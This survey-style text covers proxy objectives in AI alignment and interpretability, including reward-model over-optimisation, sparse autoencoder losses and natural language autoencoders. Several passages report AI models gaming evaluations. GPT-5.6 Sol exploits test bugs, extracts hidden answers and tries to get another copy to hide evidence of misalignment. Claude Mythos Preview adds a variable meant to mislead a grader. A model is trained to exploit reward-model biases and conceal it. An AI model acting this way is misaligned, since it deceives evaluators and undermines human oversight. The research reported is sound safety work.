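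The guarantee depends on staying near familiar behaviour. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that can move the world into any state. They represent states as points in a box, and human value as a continuous function f that takes every value from 0 to 1. Before deployment, developers check that the agent's own value function, g, differs from f by more than α with probability below β, for states drawn at random from some smooth distribution. According to their Theorem 5.1, however small α and β are, some g passes this check and still leads to the worst possible outcome once the agent optimises hard enough.

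Cross and colleagues construct g by adding a spike to f at the state people value least, so that g is highest there. They make the spike narrow enough that random checks almost never land on it. They concede that this proxy is not "particularly natural", that strong checks would probably leave mostly well-aligned proxies, and that they have shown only that harmful ones exist. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on such checks alone, but it does not estimate the danger.

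A second result in the paper involves a more ordinary error. Suppose an agent that runs a restaurant cares about the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, as its owners do, but weighs them differently. It might spend its whole budget on cheap ingredients and serve as many bad meals as possible. Nothing could then improve satisfaction without reducing the number of meals, but the owners could still hate the outcome. Cross and colleagues suggest limiting how hard an agent optimises, for example with quantilizers, which pick at random from the better actions.

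### Missing the objective and misstating it

These theorems mostly concern systems that succeed in optimising the proxy. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that training never quite achieves this, and they distinguish two errors. The first is failing to optimise the stated objective. A network of limited size may be unable to represent the best solution, its training data differ from the world, and training usually stops short of the minimum. For example, a vision model that has learned to recognise insects in photographs full of foliage may miss an insect on an unusual background, even though its objective could be exactly right. The second error is stating the wrong objective, which is a failure of outer alignment.

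The remedies for these errors can conflict. More computation and a larger network bring a model closer to its stated objective, which is harmful if the objective rewards memorised tables. Stopping early meets the objective less fully but may preserve more of what the developer wanted. Maier and colleagues recommend limiting optimisation, either by stopping early or by restricting what the network can represent.

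Maier and colleagues' case for a limit draws on other researchers' results about the tails of distributions. If the developer's goal has a heavier tail than the gap between proxy and goal, optimising the proxy stays useful. As the gap's tail gets heavier, further optimisation stops helping and then becomes harmful, leaving the goal less well met. They think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because a proxy leaves so much of the systems' conduct unconstrained, and they add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the harmful case is the usual one. The results cover particular families of distributions, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed.

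### Over-optimised reward models

To watch true value fall during optimisation, researchers need a way to compute it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge. They used this "gold" model to label which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised the output of GPT-3-series models against each proxy, either by RL or by generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest.

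The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n and R = d(α − β log d) for RL,

where α reflects the initial gain and β how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked like stopping early, though they warn that this could depend on their training settings.

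Later researchers found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions from outside the training set, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

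Training too much on a flawed score can lower quality, but it doesn't always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest scorer does no harm. The same paper cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward could improve throughout, decline from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore overgeneralises when it concludes that too much training on a flawed score will eventually lower quality. It adds that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, with smaller gains each time.

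Optimisation can also go wrong without any change to a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an experiment by Wahi that measured how well a model's reasons matched the approved ones. Changing the prompt raised this score from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had picked up the right vocabulary without becoming more precise at identifying defects.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The developer learns about them from M comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. At a KL divergence of K, the gain in true reward is at most

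σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term in the bracket comes from counting the relevant answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The developer can do no better than pick the best of those, as in the 1,000-program example, except that here the data limit the number of candidates. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the reference model cannot raise the ceiling. More data raises it only slowly. If pM grows from 1,000 to a million, the ceiling rises by about 38%.

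Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. This is good evidence for the rule in this setup, but a gold model is still a stand-in for people and has its own errors. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their "true" reward could also be hacked with enough optimisation, so they did not train a language model on it.

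### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator's measure can also fail when a model games the test itself, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when METR estimated its time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) in June 2026. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR worked out the estimate in three ways:

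| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Counting the runs in which it cheated as failures understates its ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes credits it for finding the answers. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. If the model had cheated on tasks at random, METR could have discarded those runs and lost only some precision.

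METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on long-term trends and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and judged that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

METR found it reassuring that the model's misconduct was overt enough for OpenAI to catch and report. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misalignment. The rate of detected cheating is therefore also a proxy. METR says that checking whether a drop in that rate is real would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators do not get in a traditional pre-release test.

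## Objectives for breaking a model into parts

Interpretability researchers optimise proxies too, because no formula measures how well a person understands a network. Most of their proxies score a decomposition, which describes what a model computes as a sum of simpler parts. The best known is the loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which describes each activation using a few features from a long learned list. Someone investigating a coding model could use an SAE to notice that a feature for "this report is false" becomes active while the model tells its user that the parser works.

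### What the sparse autoencoder loss rewards

An SAE has one unit for each feature on its list. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a strength for every unit, h = ReLU(W_E a + b_E), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder multiplies each unit's direction by the unit's strength and adds up the results, â = W_D h + b_D. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard loss as

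L = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the strengths and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. The reconstruction term rewards the SAE for preserving everything about a, including variation that the model never uses. The sparsity term rewards a low total strength. Researchers include it because a person can make sense of 50 active features but not of 50,000. Neither term depends on whether a feature means anything to anyone.

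Researchers would rather penalise the number of active units than the sum of their strengths. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain that gradient descent can't minimise the count directly because the count's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Researchers therefore penalise the sum as a proxy. But an SAE could halve this penalty without switching off any units or changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

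The penalty also makes an SAE understate how strongly a feature is present, an effect known as shrinkage. For a lone feature of true strength 1, the SAE's estimate h minimises (1 − h)² + λh, so h = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ is 0.2. Several later designs avoid this. Top-k SAEs keep only the k largest strengths and need no penalty, and gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.

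Even if the penalty counted active units correctly, it would still have a more serious fault, which is that it favours merging features that always occur together. Suppose a model has two features, "this is a bug report" and "the user is in a hurry", with perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂ of length 1. In the training data they always occur together at strength 1, so the activation is v₁ + v₂. An SAE with a unit for each feature has strengths of 1 and 1, so its penalty is 2λ. An SAE with a single unit pointing along (v₁ + v₂)/√2 needs a strength of only √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the merged unit has the lower loss. Counting active units would favour the merged unit even more, because it would count one unit instead of two.

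The merged unit can mislead even though no amount of this data could separate the features, because the model may use them for different purposes, and one may occur without the other once people start using the model. The loss can also favour misleading units when features do occur separately. Text about pigs activates both "mammal", m, and "pig", p, which we can again take to be perpendicular. With a unit for each, the penalty for a pig is 2λ. The SAE can instead give pigs a unit along (m + p)/√2 and reserve the mammal unit for other mammals. This lowers the penalty for a pig to 1.41λ, leaves the penalty for other mammals at λ, and keeps the reconstruction perfect, but the mammal unit no longer fires for pigs.

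This is called feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" unit that fires on 95% of such words but misses an arbitrary 5%. The gap is easy to overlook because the unit looks right on most examples. A "false report" unit might fire on every false report except those about test results, and someone using it to investigate a coding model would wrongly conclude that the model's reports about tests were honest.

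Perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found real features. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) built artificial activations from features they had chosen, so that they could check whether an SAE recovered them. They found solutions with almost no reconstruction error whose learned directions matched none of the true features. When an SAE has more units than there are features, many different solutions can reconstruct the activations.

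Training can also stop short of a good solution. In one of their examples, two perpendicular features never occur together and the SAE has two units. One unit fires for both features and outputs half of each, and the other never fires. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both come out as (½, ½), each with an error of ½, so the total error is 1 when zero is possible. The gradient is zero for both the encoder and the decoder, so neither changes. In Maier and colleagues' distinction between missing an objective and misstating it, the stuck SAE has missed its objective, whereas the merged bug-report unit perfectly meets a misstated one. Tang and colleagues propose tying some of the learned features to directions that researchers already know. This improved recovery in their tests, but it can't help with concepts whose directions nobody knows.

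### Better reconstruction and better features

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the SAEs that reconstruct activations best at a given sparsity also do best on other tests, as they would if reconstruction were a good proxy for interpretation. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and scored them on eight measures. One measure starts with a classifier that predicts people's professions from activations but also relies on their gender. The researchers switch off a few SAE units related to gender, typically 20. If those units contain all the information about gender and little else, the classifier should get better at predicting professions.

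The most informative results came from Matryoshka SAEs. These replace the single reconstruction error with a sum of errors, Σ ‖a − â_m‖², where â_m uses only the first m features and m takes several values. The first few features must therefore reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own. This discourages absorption because, when m is small, there is no room for a separate pig feature, so the mammal feature has to cover pigs too.

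On Gemma-2-2B, with fewer than 100 active features, Matryoshka SAEs ranked only fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption and the gender test, where the margins were 30% to 40%. When Karvonen and colleagues lengthened the list from about 4,000 features to 65,000, reconstruction improved for every design. Most designs became worse at separating concepts, though Matryoshka SAEs generally became better at it. A researcher who chose a design by its reconstruction score would have rejected the best one for these purposes, and might then have made the chosen one worse at separating concepts by enlarging it.

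The advantage did not appear in the gender test on Pythia-160M, and it often disappeared when more than 200 features were active. The tests also cover only concepts for which labelled data exist. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining their eight measures into one score because the weights would be arbitrary, so SAEBench does not supply a better training objective.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, offer an explanation for such results. They describe an SAE by three numbers: its rate R, the average number of active units; its distortion D, the average reconstruction error; and its polysemanticity P, the extent to which its units mix concepts. For m units with directions d_i and true concepts v_ℓ,

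P = (1/m) Σ_i (1 − max_ℓ cos²(d_i, v_ℓ)).

P is 0 if every unit points along a single concept. The merged bug-report unit lies at 45° to both of its concepts, so cos² is ½ and P is 0.5. Requiring a lower P cannot improve the best rate available at a given distortion, because it only rules out some SAEs.

How much purity raises D + R depends on the data. Mencattini and colleagues assume that concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent, and that each unit is an exact sum of concepts. For an SAE with only pure units, D + R then equals the average number of concepts present. In the bug-report example this average is 2, so a pure SAE can use two units with no error or one unit with an error of 1, while the merged SAE uses one unit with no error.

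They also work out when merging pays for concepts that sometimes occur apart. Suppose an SAE has two units for three concepts, i, j and k. It can represent j and k separately and ignore i, or it can replace the unit for j with a joint unit for i + j. The joint unit gives a lower error if

p_ij + p_ijk > p_j + p_jk,

where each p is the probability that exactly those concepts are present. This means that i must be present in more than half of the inputs that contain j. By the same reasoning, merging beats an SAE that ignores j only if j is present in more than half of the inputs that contain i.

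Correlation is therefore a poor guide to which concepts an SAE will merge. Two unrelated concepts meet both conditions if each is present 60% of the time. Concepts with a correlation of about 0.4 can meet neither, for example when each is present 1% of the time and they occur together 0.4% of the time.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that making features purer without raising rate or distortion requires different training data, not a new architecture or optimiser. This follows from assumptions they acknowledge are unrealistic. A researcher who wants to understand a model also has no reason to hold rate and distortion fixed. Matryoshka SAEs made a good trade by giving up some reconstruction accuracy for cleaner features.

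A test on images gave a similar result. Vision models divide a picture into patches, and the ordinary SAE loss treats each patch separately, so shuffling the patches would not change the loss. An SAE may therefore explain one patch of grass with one feature and the next with another. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) splits each patch's feature strengths into a smooth part, s, and a local part, r, and adds two penalties to the usual loss. The first, proportional to Σ w_ij‖s_i − s_j‖², discourages differences in the smooth part between neighbouring patches i and j. The second confines r to local detail.

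The resulting SAEs recovered known concepts better than ordinary SAEs did in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. But the synthetic images had the same smooth and local parts that the method assumes, so the results on DINOv2, a real vision model, are better evidence. Features on DINOv2 matched concepts more closely and covered whole regions for all four kinds of SAE tested. Reconstruction got worse, mainly in fine detail.

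Most of these tests need known concepts. Automated interpretability is a common alternative that does not. A language model reads passages that activate a unit, writes a description of the unit, and uses the description to predict which other passages will activate the unit. The score is the share of correct predictions. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello tested this score on pairs of SAEs in which one was at least as good as the other on both rate and distortion. According to their theory, that SAE should have less pure features, but the automated score ranked it higher in 89% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

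They take this as evidence against the score, but the theory is about the purest SAE possible at each rate and distortion, and trained SAEs may fall well short of that. One SAE can beat another on rate, distortion and purity at once simply because it is better trained. The audit would then count a correct score as an error.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with higher automated interpretability scores are better for steering. To steer a model, researchers add a feature's direction to the model's activations, which should make it write about the feature's concept. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models and had another model judge whether the steered text contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance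 was 0.298, so if you picked two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one would steer better about 65% of the time.

The association was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active features. With 520 or more, the estimates were slightly negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Wang and colleagues then used only the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions. Steering improved by about half over the best earlier selection method, and the overall association disappeared. The automated score is therefore a weak proxy for steering. It might still be a good proxy for finding dishonesty. Researchers can test this by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether the tool helps someone find it.

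The choice of objective depends on what the tool is for. Barez and colleagues consider SAEs suited to exploration, when researchers don't yet know which features exist, and prefer probes and other supervised methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. To study how a layer transforms its input, they recommend transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict the layer's output from its input. They do not say which SAE design is best.

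### Matching the model's outputs

An ordinary SAE can spend many features on variation in the activations that has no effect on what the model writes. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the effect instead. They replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model as usual and compared the new output probabilities, ŷ, with the original ones, y. The loss is

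L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖h‖₁,

where φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Braun and colleagues also trained a version that matches the activations at later layers as well as the outputs. The table compares three SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, chosen because they damage its predictions by similar amounts.

| What the SAE learns to match | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in next-word loss |
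|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's outputs | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Outputs and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training SAEs to match the model's outputs cuts the number of active features by more than half. But researchers had previously used the effect on a model's predictions to check SAEs, and Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on that same measure. They raise the Goodhart's law objection themselves, and answer that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it is right to optimise measures of performance directly. In effect, they argue that the proxy is close enough to the target to optimise safely.

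Training an SAE only to match the model's outputs does not make its features a reliable guide to how the model normally works. In experiments, inserting such an SAE left activations at every later layer much further from the originals than inserting an ordinary SAE did, although the final probabilities were just as close. The model was reaching nearly the same predictions through different intermediate computations. Two SAEs trained this way from different random starting points also learned quite different features, although both scored well.

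Braun and colleagues had anticipated the problem, which is why they trained the version that also matches later activations. Its loss for an SAE at layer l of a model with N layers is

L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖h‖₁ + β/(N − l) · Σ_{k>l} ‖â⁽ᵏ⁾ − a⁽ᵏ⁾‖²,

where β sets the strength of the new term and k runs over the later layers. Later activations then stayed about as close to the originals as with an ordinary SAE. That is unsurprising, since the loss now rewards it. It is more telling that SAEs from different starting points learned similar features again, because no term in the loss rewards that. The automated interpretability scores were also at least as good as those of ordinary SAEs. The improved objective therefore passes checks that output matching alone fails, but Braun and colleagues tried it only on GPT-2 small and a model with a million parameters. Training also took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

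Like ordinary reconstruction, this objective gives little weight to rare behaviour. Suppose a feature matters for one token in 100,000, and leaving it out changes the output there by a KL divergence of 1. The average divergence rises by only 0.00001, whereas all three SAEs in the table raise the next-word loss by more than 0.1. Training would therefore put little pressure on the SAE to include the feature, even if it represented a false report. Researchers could train on more text in which the model lies, but only if they already suspected that it lied and could find examples.

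Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, also object that the SAE loss describes one layer in isolation. They want the features at each layer to determine the features at the next. If Ψ(x) is the list of features for activations x, and u is the input that arrives from other tokens, the condition is

Ψ(x_next) = AΨ(x) + Bu

for some fixed matrices A and B. The eigenvalues of A, which describe how much it stretches or shrinks its inputs, do not depend on the coordinates anyone uses. Dhor and Chen proved that the error in estimating them shrinks in proportion to 1/√M for M samples. Adding a penalty for violating the condition to the SAE loss reduced the disagreement between estimates from two halves of the data by 41%, at the same sparsity.

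These eigenvalues are a repeatable property of the network, but they do not explain it. Dhor and Chen used the corresponding directions to predict what happens when researchers remove parts of GPT-2's processing in a well-studied grammatical task. These directions did better than random ones but worse than principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Dhor and Chen concluded that researchers cannot necessarily interpret what they can reliably identify. Agreement between runs is therefore a useful check on an SAE, but it does not show that the SAE is informative.

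### Preferring the shortest description

An SAE with a separate unit for every activation in its training data would reconstruct the data perfectly with one active unit each time. It would also explain nothing, like the coding agent's table of memorised inputs. A sparsity penalty does not rule it out, but a penalty on the length of the whole description can. The idea is to imagine sending the activations to someone else as a message and to minimise

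total length = length of the feature list + Σ (length of the active features + length of the error),

where the sum runs over all the activations. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello use a version of this idea, which they take from a 2024 paper by Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey. In their version, however, the sender and receiver already share the feature list, so its length doesn't count.

Whether the list of feature directions counts towards the total makes a large difference. Suppose each activation consists of 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 small, at 8 bits each, so sending one directly takes 6,144 bits. An SAE with 65,536 features, of which 50 are active, needs 16 bits to name each active feature and perhaps 8 for its strength, or 1,200 bits plus whatever it takes to correct the error. For a billion activations, an SAE that memorises each one with its own unit needs far fewer, only about 30 bits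 to name the right unit. But it must also send a direction for every unit, which brings its total to 6,174 bits per activation, slightly more than sending the activation directly. The ordinary SAE's list adds only 0.4 bits per activation because all the activations share it.

A code that accounts for how features depend on each other could also remove the reward for absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so a message that includes "pig" needs no extra bits for "mammal", and merging the two in the SAE would not shorten it. The calculation above uses 24 bits for every active feature regardless of the others, so it would still favour a special pig unit. It would also still favour the merged bug-report unit, which needs only one direction on the list.

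Rare features are more likely to be included under this objective than when the list has a fixed length. Adding a direction lengthens the description by 6,144 bits, so a feature that saves 20 bits whenever it occurs shortens the total once it has occurred 308 times. But description length is a proxy for understanding. The list that gives the shortest description may not match the concepts people use, and the result depends on how the researcher chooses to encode strengths and errors. Natural language autoencoders address the mismatch with human concepts by using ordinary text as the description.

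### Decomposing the weights

SAEs and their variants describe the activations a network produces. Its weights determine how it produces them, so researchers have also tried to break the weights into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the set of components that gives the shortest description of its behaviour, per input, over the training data. If θ* is the full set of weights and P_c are the components, the method aims for

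Σ_c P_c = θ* and f(x, Σ_{c∈A(x)} P_c) ≈ f(x, θ*),

where f is the network's output and A(x) is the small set of components active on input x. The components should add up to the original weights, a few of them should be enough to reproduce the output on any one input, and each should be simple.

A tiny network shows why all three requirements matter. Suppose it doubles one number and reverses the sign of another, so its weights form the matrix diag(2, −1). Two copies of diag(1, −½) add up to the right weights, but every input needs both. A single component containing the whole matrix also matches the weights, and every input needs only that component, but this doesn't break the network into parts. The useful answer is diag(2, 0) plus diag(0, −1). Each component does one job, and the input (3, 0) needs only the doubling component. The simplicity requirement favours this answer over the single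 component.

Merging remains a problem, though. If both numbers are nonzero in every training example, the useful decomposition always needs two components, while a single large component is enough on its own. Whether training separates the two numbers then depends on how heavily the objective weighs simplicity against the number of active components. Researchers must choose that weighting without knowing the right answer, much as they choose λ for an SAE.

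The method decides which components are active by using gradients to estimate how much each one matters for a given input. It adds up the k most important, runs the network again with only those and trains them to reproduce the original output. This ranking is another proxy, because a gradient describes the effect of a slight change to a component, which may differ greatly from the effect of removing it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps the three requirements but replaces the ranking. It learns how important each component is for an input and, during training, removes random amounts of the unimportant ones to check that the output stays the same.

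*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduces an adversarial successor that looks for the smallest sets of components that are both necessary and sufficient for the network's output on any given input. This is hard to verify because, if 100 components are supposedly unnecessary for an input, there are about 10³⁰ ways to remove some of them, and random removals could easily miss a combination that changes the output. Searching for the most damaging removal is a stricter test than sampling removals at random.

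Components made from a network's own weights may be harder to dismiss as inventions of the tool than SAE features are. But a network running on only part of its weights could still reach the right output by an unusual route, so the components must pass the kind of check that exposed this problem in SAEs trained to match outputs. Requiring the components to add up to the full weights is also appealing for alignment, because they must then include the weights for any cheating mechanism, even one that the training data never triggers and an SAE therefore couldn't learn. However, those weights could be spread across components that do ordinary work, and no output on the training data would reveal this.

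### Training the model itself to be sparse

Developers could also train a model to be easier to take apart. Barez and colleagues call this interpretability by design, and one form of it is weight-sparse training. In its simplest form, the developer minimises the usual next-word loss while limiting the number of weights that are not zero:

minimise −log p, averaged over the training text, subject to ‖θ‖₀ ≤ K.

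The limit K makes the network's wiring easier to follow. Tracing a result back through three layers involves a billion possible routes if each unit reads from 1,000 others, but only 125 if each reads from five. Researchers might then follow how a coding model arrived at "all the tests pass" without training a separate tool whose features could be misleading.

But having few connections does not guarantee that each unit has a simple meaning. The objective rewards accurate prediction with few connections, and a single unit that responds to both bug reports and hurried users may reduce the number of connections, just as it reduces activation in an SAE. Researchers would still need to check what each unit represents. A tight limit on weights also leaves less capacity for predicting text, so the developer has to accept a weaker model or build a larger network.

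Unlike training an SAE, training for this objective changes the model under study. If a developer trains a small sparse model for research and deploys an ordinary one, findings about the sparse model apply to the deployed one only if the two work in the same way. Barez and colleagues find evidence that different models learn similar algorithms, but much less evidence that they represent information in the same form. A developer might therefore learn from the sparse model how a network could detect that it is being tested, but still not know where to look for this mechanism in the deployed model.

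## Objectives for explaining a model in words

Someone still has to interpret each feature an SAE finds. Other tools avoid this step by describing activations in ordinary language. These tools are themselves language models, usually copies of the model under study. Researchers can't simply train them on correct descriptions, because nobody knows in general what an activation means. Instead, they score a description by how well a second network can rebuild the activation from it, train the tool on questions with known answers, or train it to predict the text that comes next.

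### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two networks. The verbaliser takes an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to output the original activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs at Anthropic to minimise

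L = E ‖a − R(V(a))‖²,

where a is an activation scaled to length 1, V(a) is the verbaliser's text, R is the reconstructor and E is the average over many activations. This is the SAE's reconstruction loss with text in place of a list of features. They report the result as the share of variance explained, 1 − L/E‖a − ā‖², where ā is the average activation. At 0.7, the error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average.

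Both networks update on every batch, but by different methods. The reconstructor outputs a vector, so gradient descent can bring that vector closer to the activation. The gradient cannot pass back through written words to the verbaliser, so the verbaliser learns by RL. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reward for each is −‖a − R(z)‖², where a is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Descriptions that lead to below-average errors become more probable.

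This loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Suppose a verbaliser correctly writes "tests passed" or "tests failed" about a coding model's activations. If it swapped the two phrases everywhere and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, the rebuilt activations and the loss would stay the same. The same is true of any reversible code π, since R(π⁻¹(π(z))) = R(z).

In practice, the starting point keeps the text readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one broke off. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this warm start, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and RL raised this to 0.6 to 0.8. A KL penalty discouraged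 the verbaliser from drifting too far. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the variance explained went up. Even with the warm start, writing quality declined steadily during RL.

To look for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, and the gap did not widen over training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but a code like the swapped test results would survive both paraphrase and translation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of that kind in small NLAs trained on artificial text whose facts were known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. A second reconstructor, trained separately, could make little use of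 it, so trying a separate reconstructor is a better test than paraphrasing.

### Evidence that the explanations are informative

On five tests with known answers, explanations for three Claude models became more informative as training went on. Some gains were small, such as the improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification test by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they can show that training helps but not that an NLA reveals anything a reader of the text would miss.

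An experiment on rhyme tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's explanation suggested that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation at the line break. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

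The edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, which produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. The edit mentioned no particular number, so the explanation seems to have captured a belief that affected the choice. However, the model's preference for even numbers was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

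NLAs have also produced leads about cheating. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and added a variable named "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Nothing in its visible output explained why. The NLA's explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader.

Researchers can check whether such readings change when they should, even though nobody can check them against the model's true motive. To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the explanation of any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. The share tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*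 (2026) gives rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations. These percentages are useful for comparisons but don't measure how strongly a model believes that it is in a test. In a blackmail scenario, the measured rate was even lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was in a test, because 50 tokens were a small sample of a long response.

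The most demanding test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, then taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the study claimed that reward models favour it. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered the motive behind this behaviour. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even if they had other interpretability tools. SAEs found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

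The advantage depended on the conditions. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, which included the invented study, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, and having an NLA did not significantly help agents find more of the habits. The verbaliser had also started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights contained the invented study, and its explanations may sometimes have come from those weights instead of the activation. Such explanations would still help an auditor, but they would be weaker evidence that NLAs describe what an activation contains.

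### Why false details survive

An explanation of the rhyming couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Such inventions were common, and training did not make them noticeably rarer. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for their themes and look for confirmation by other methods. Developers can check claims about the text against the text, but they can't check claims about what a model intends this way, and those are the claims they need most.

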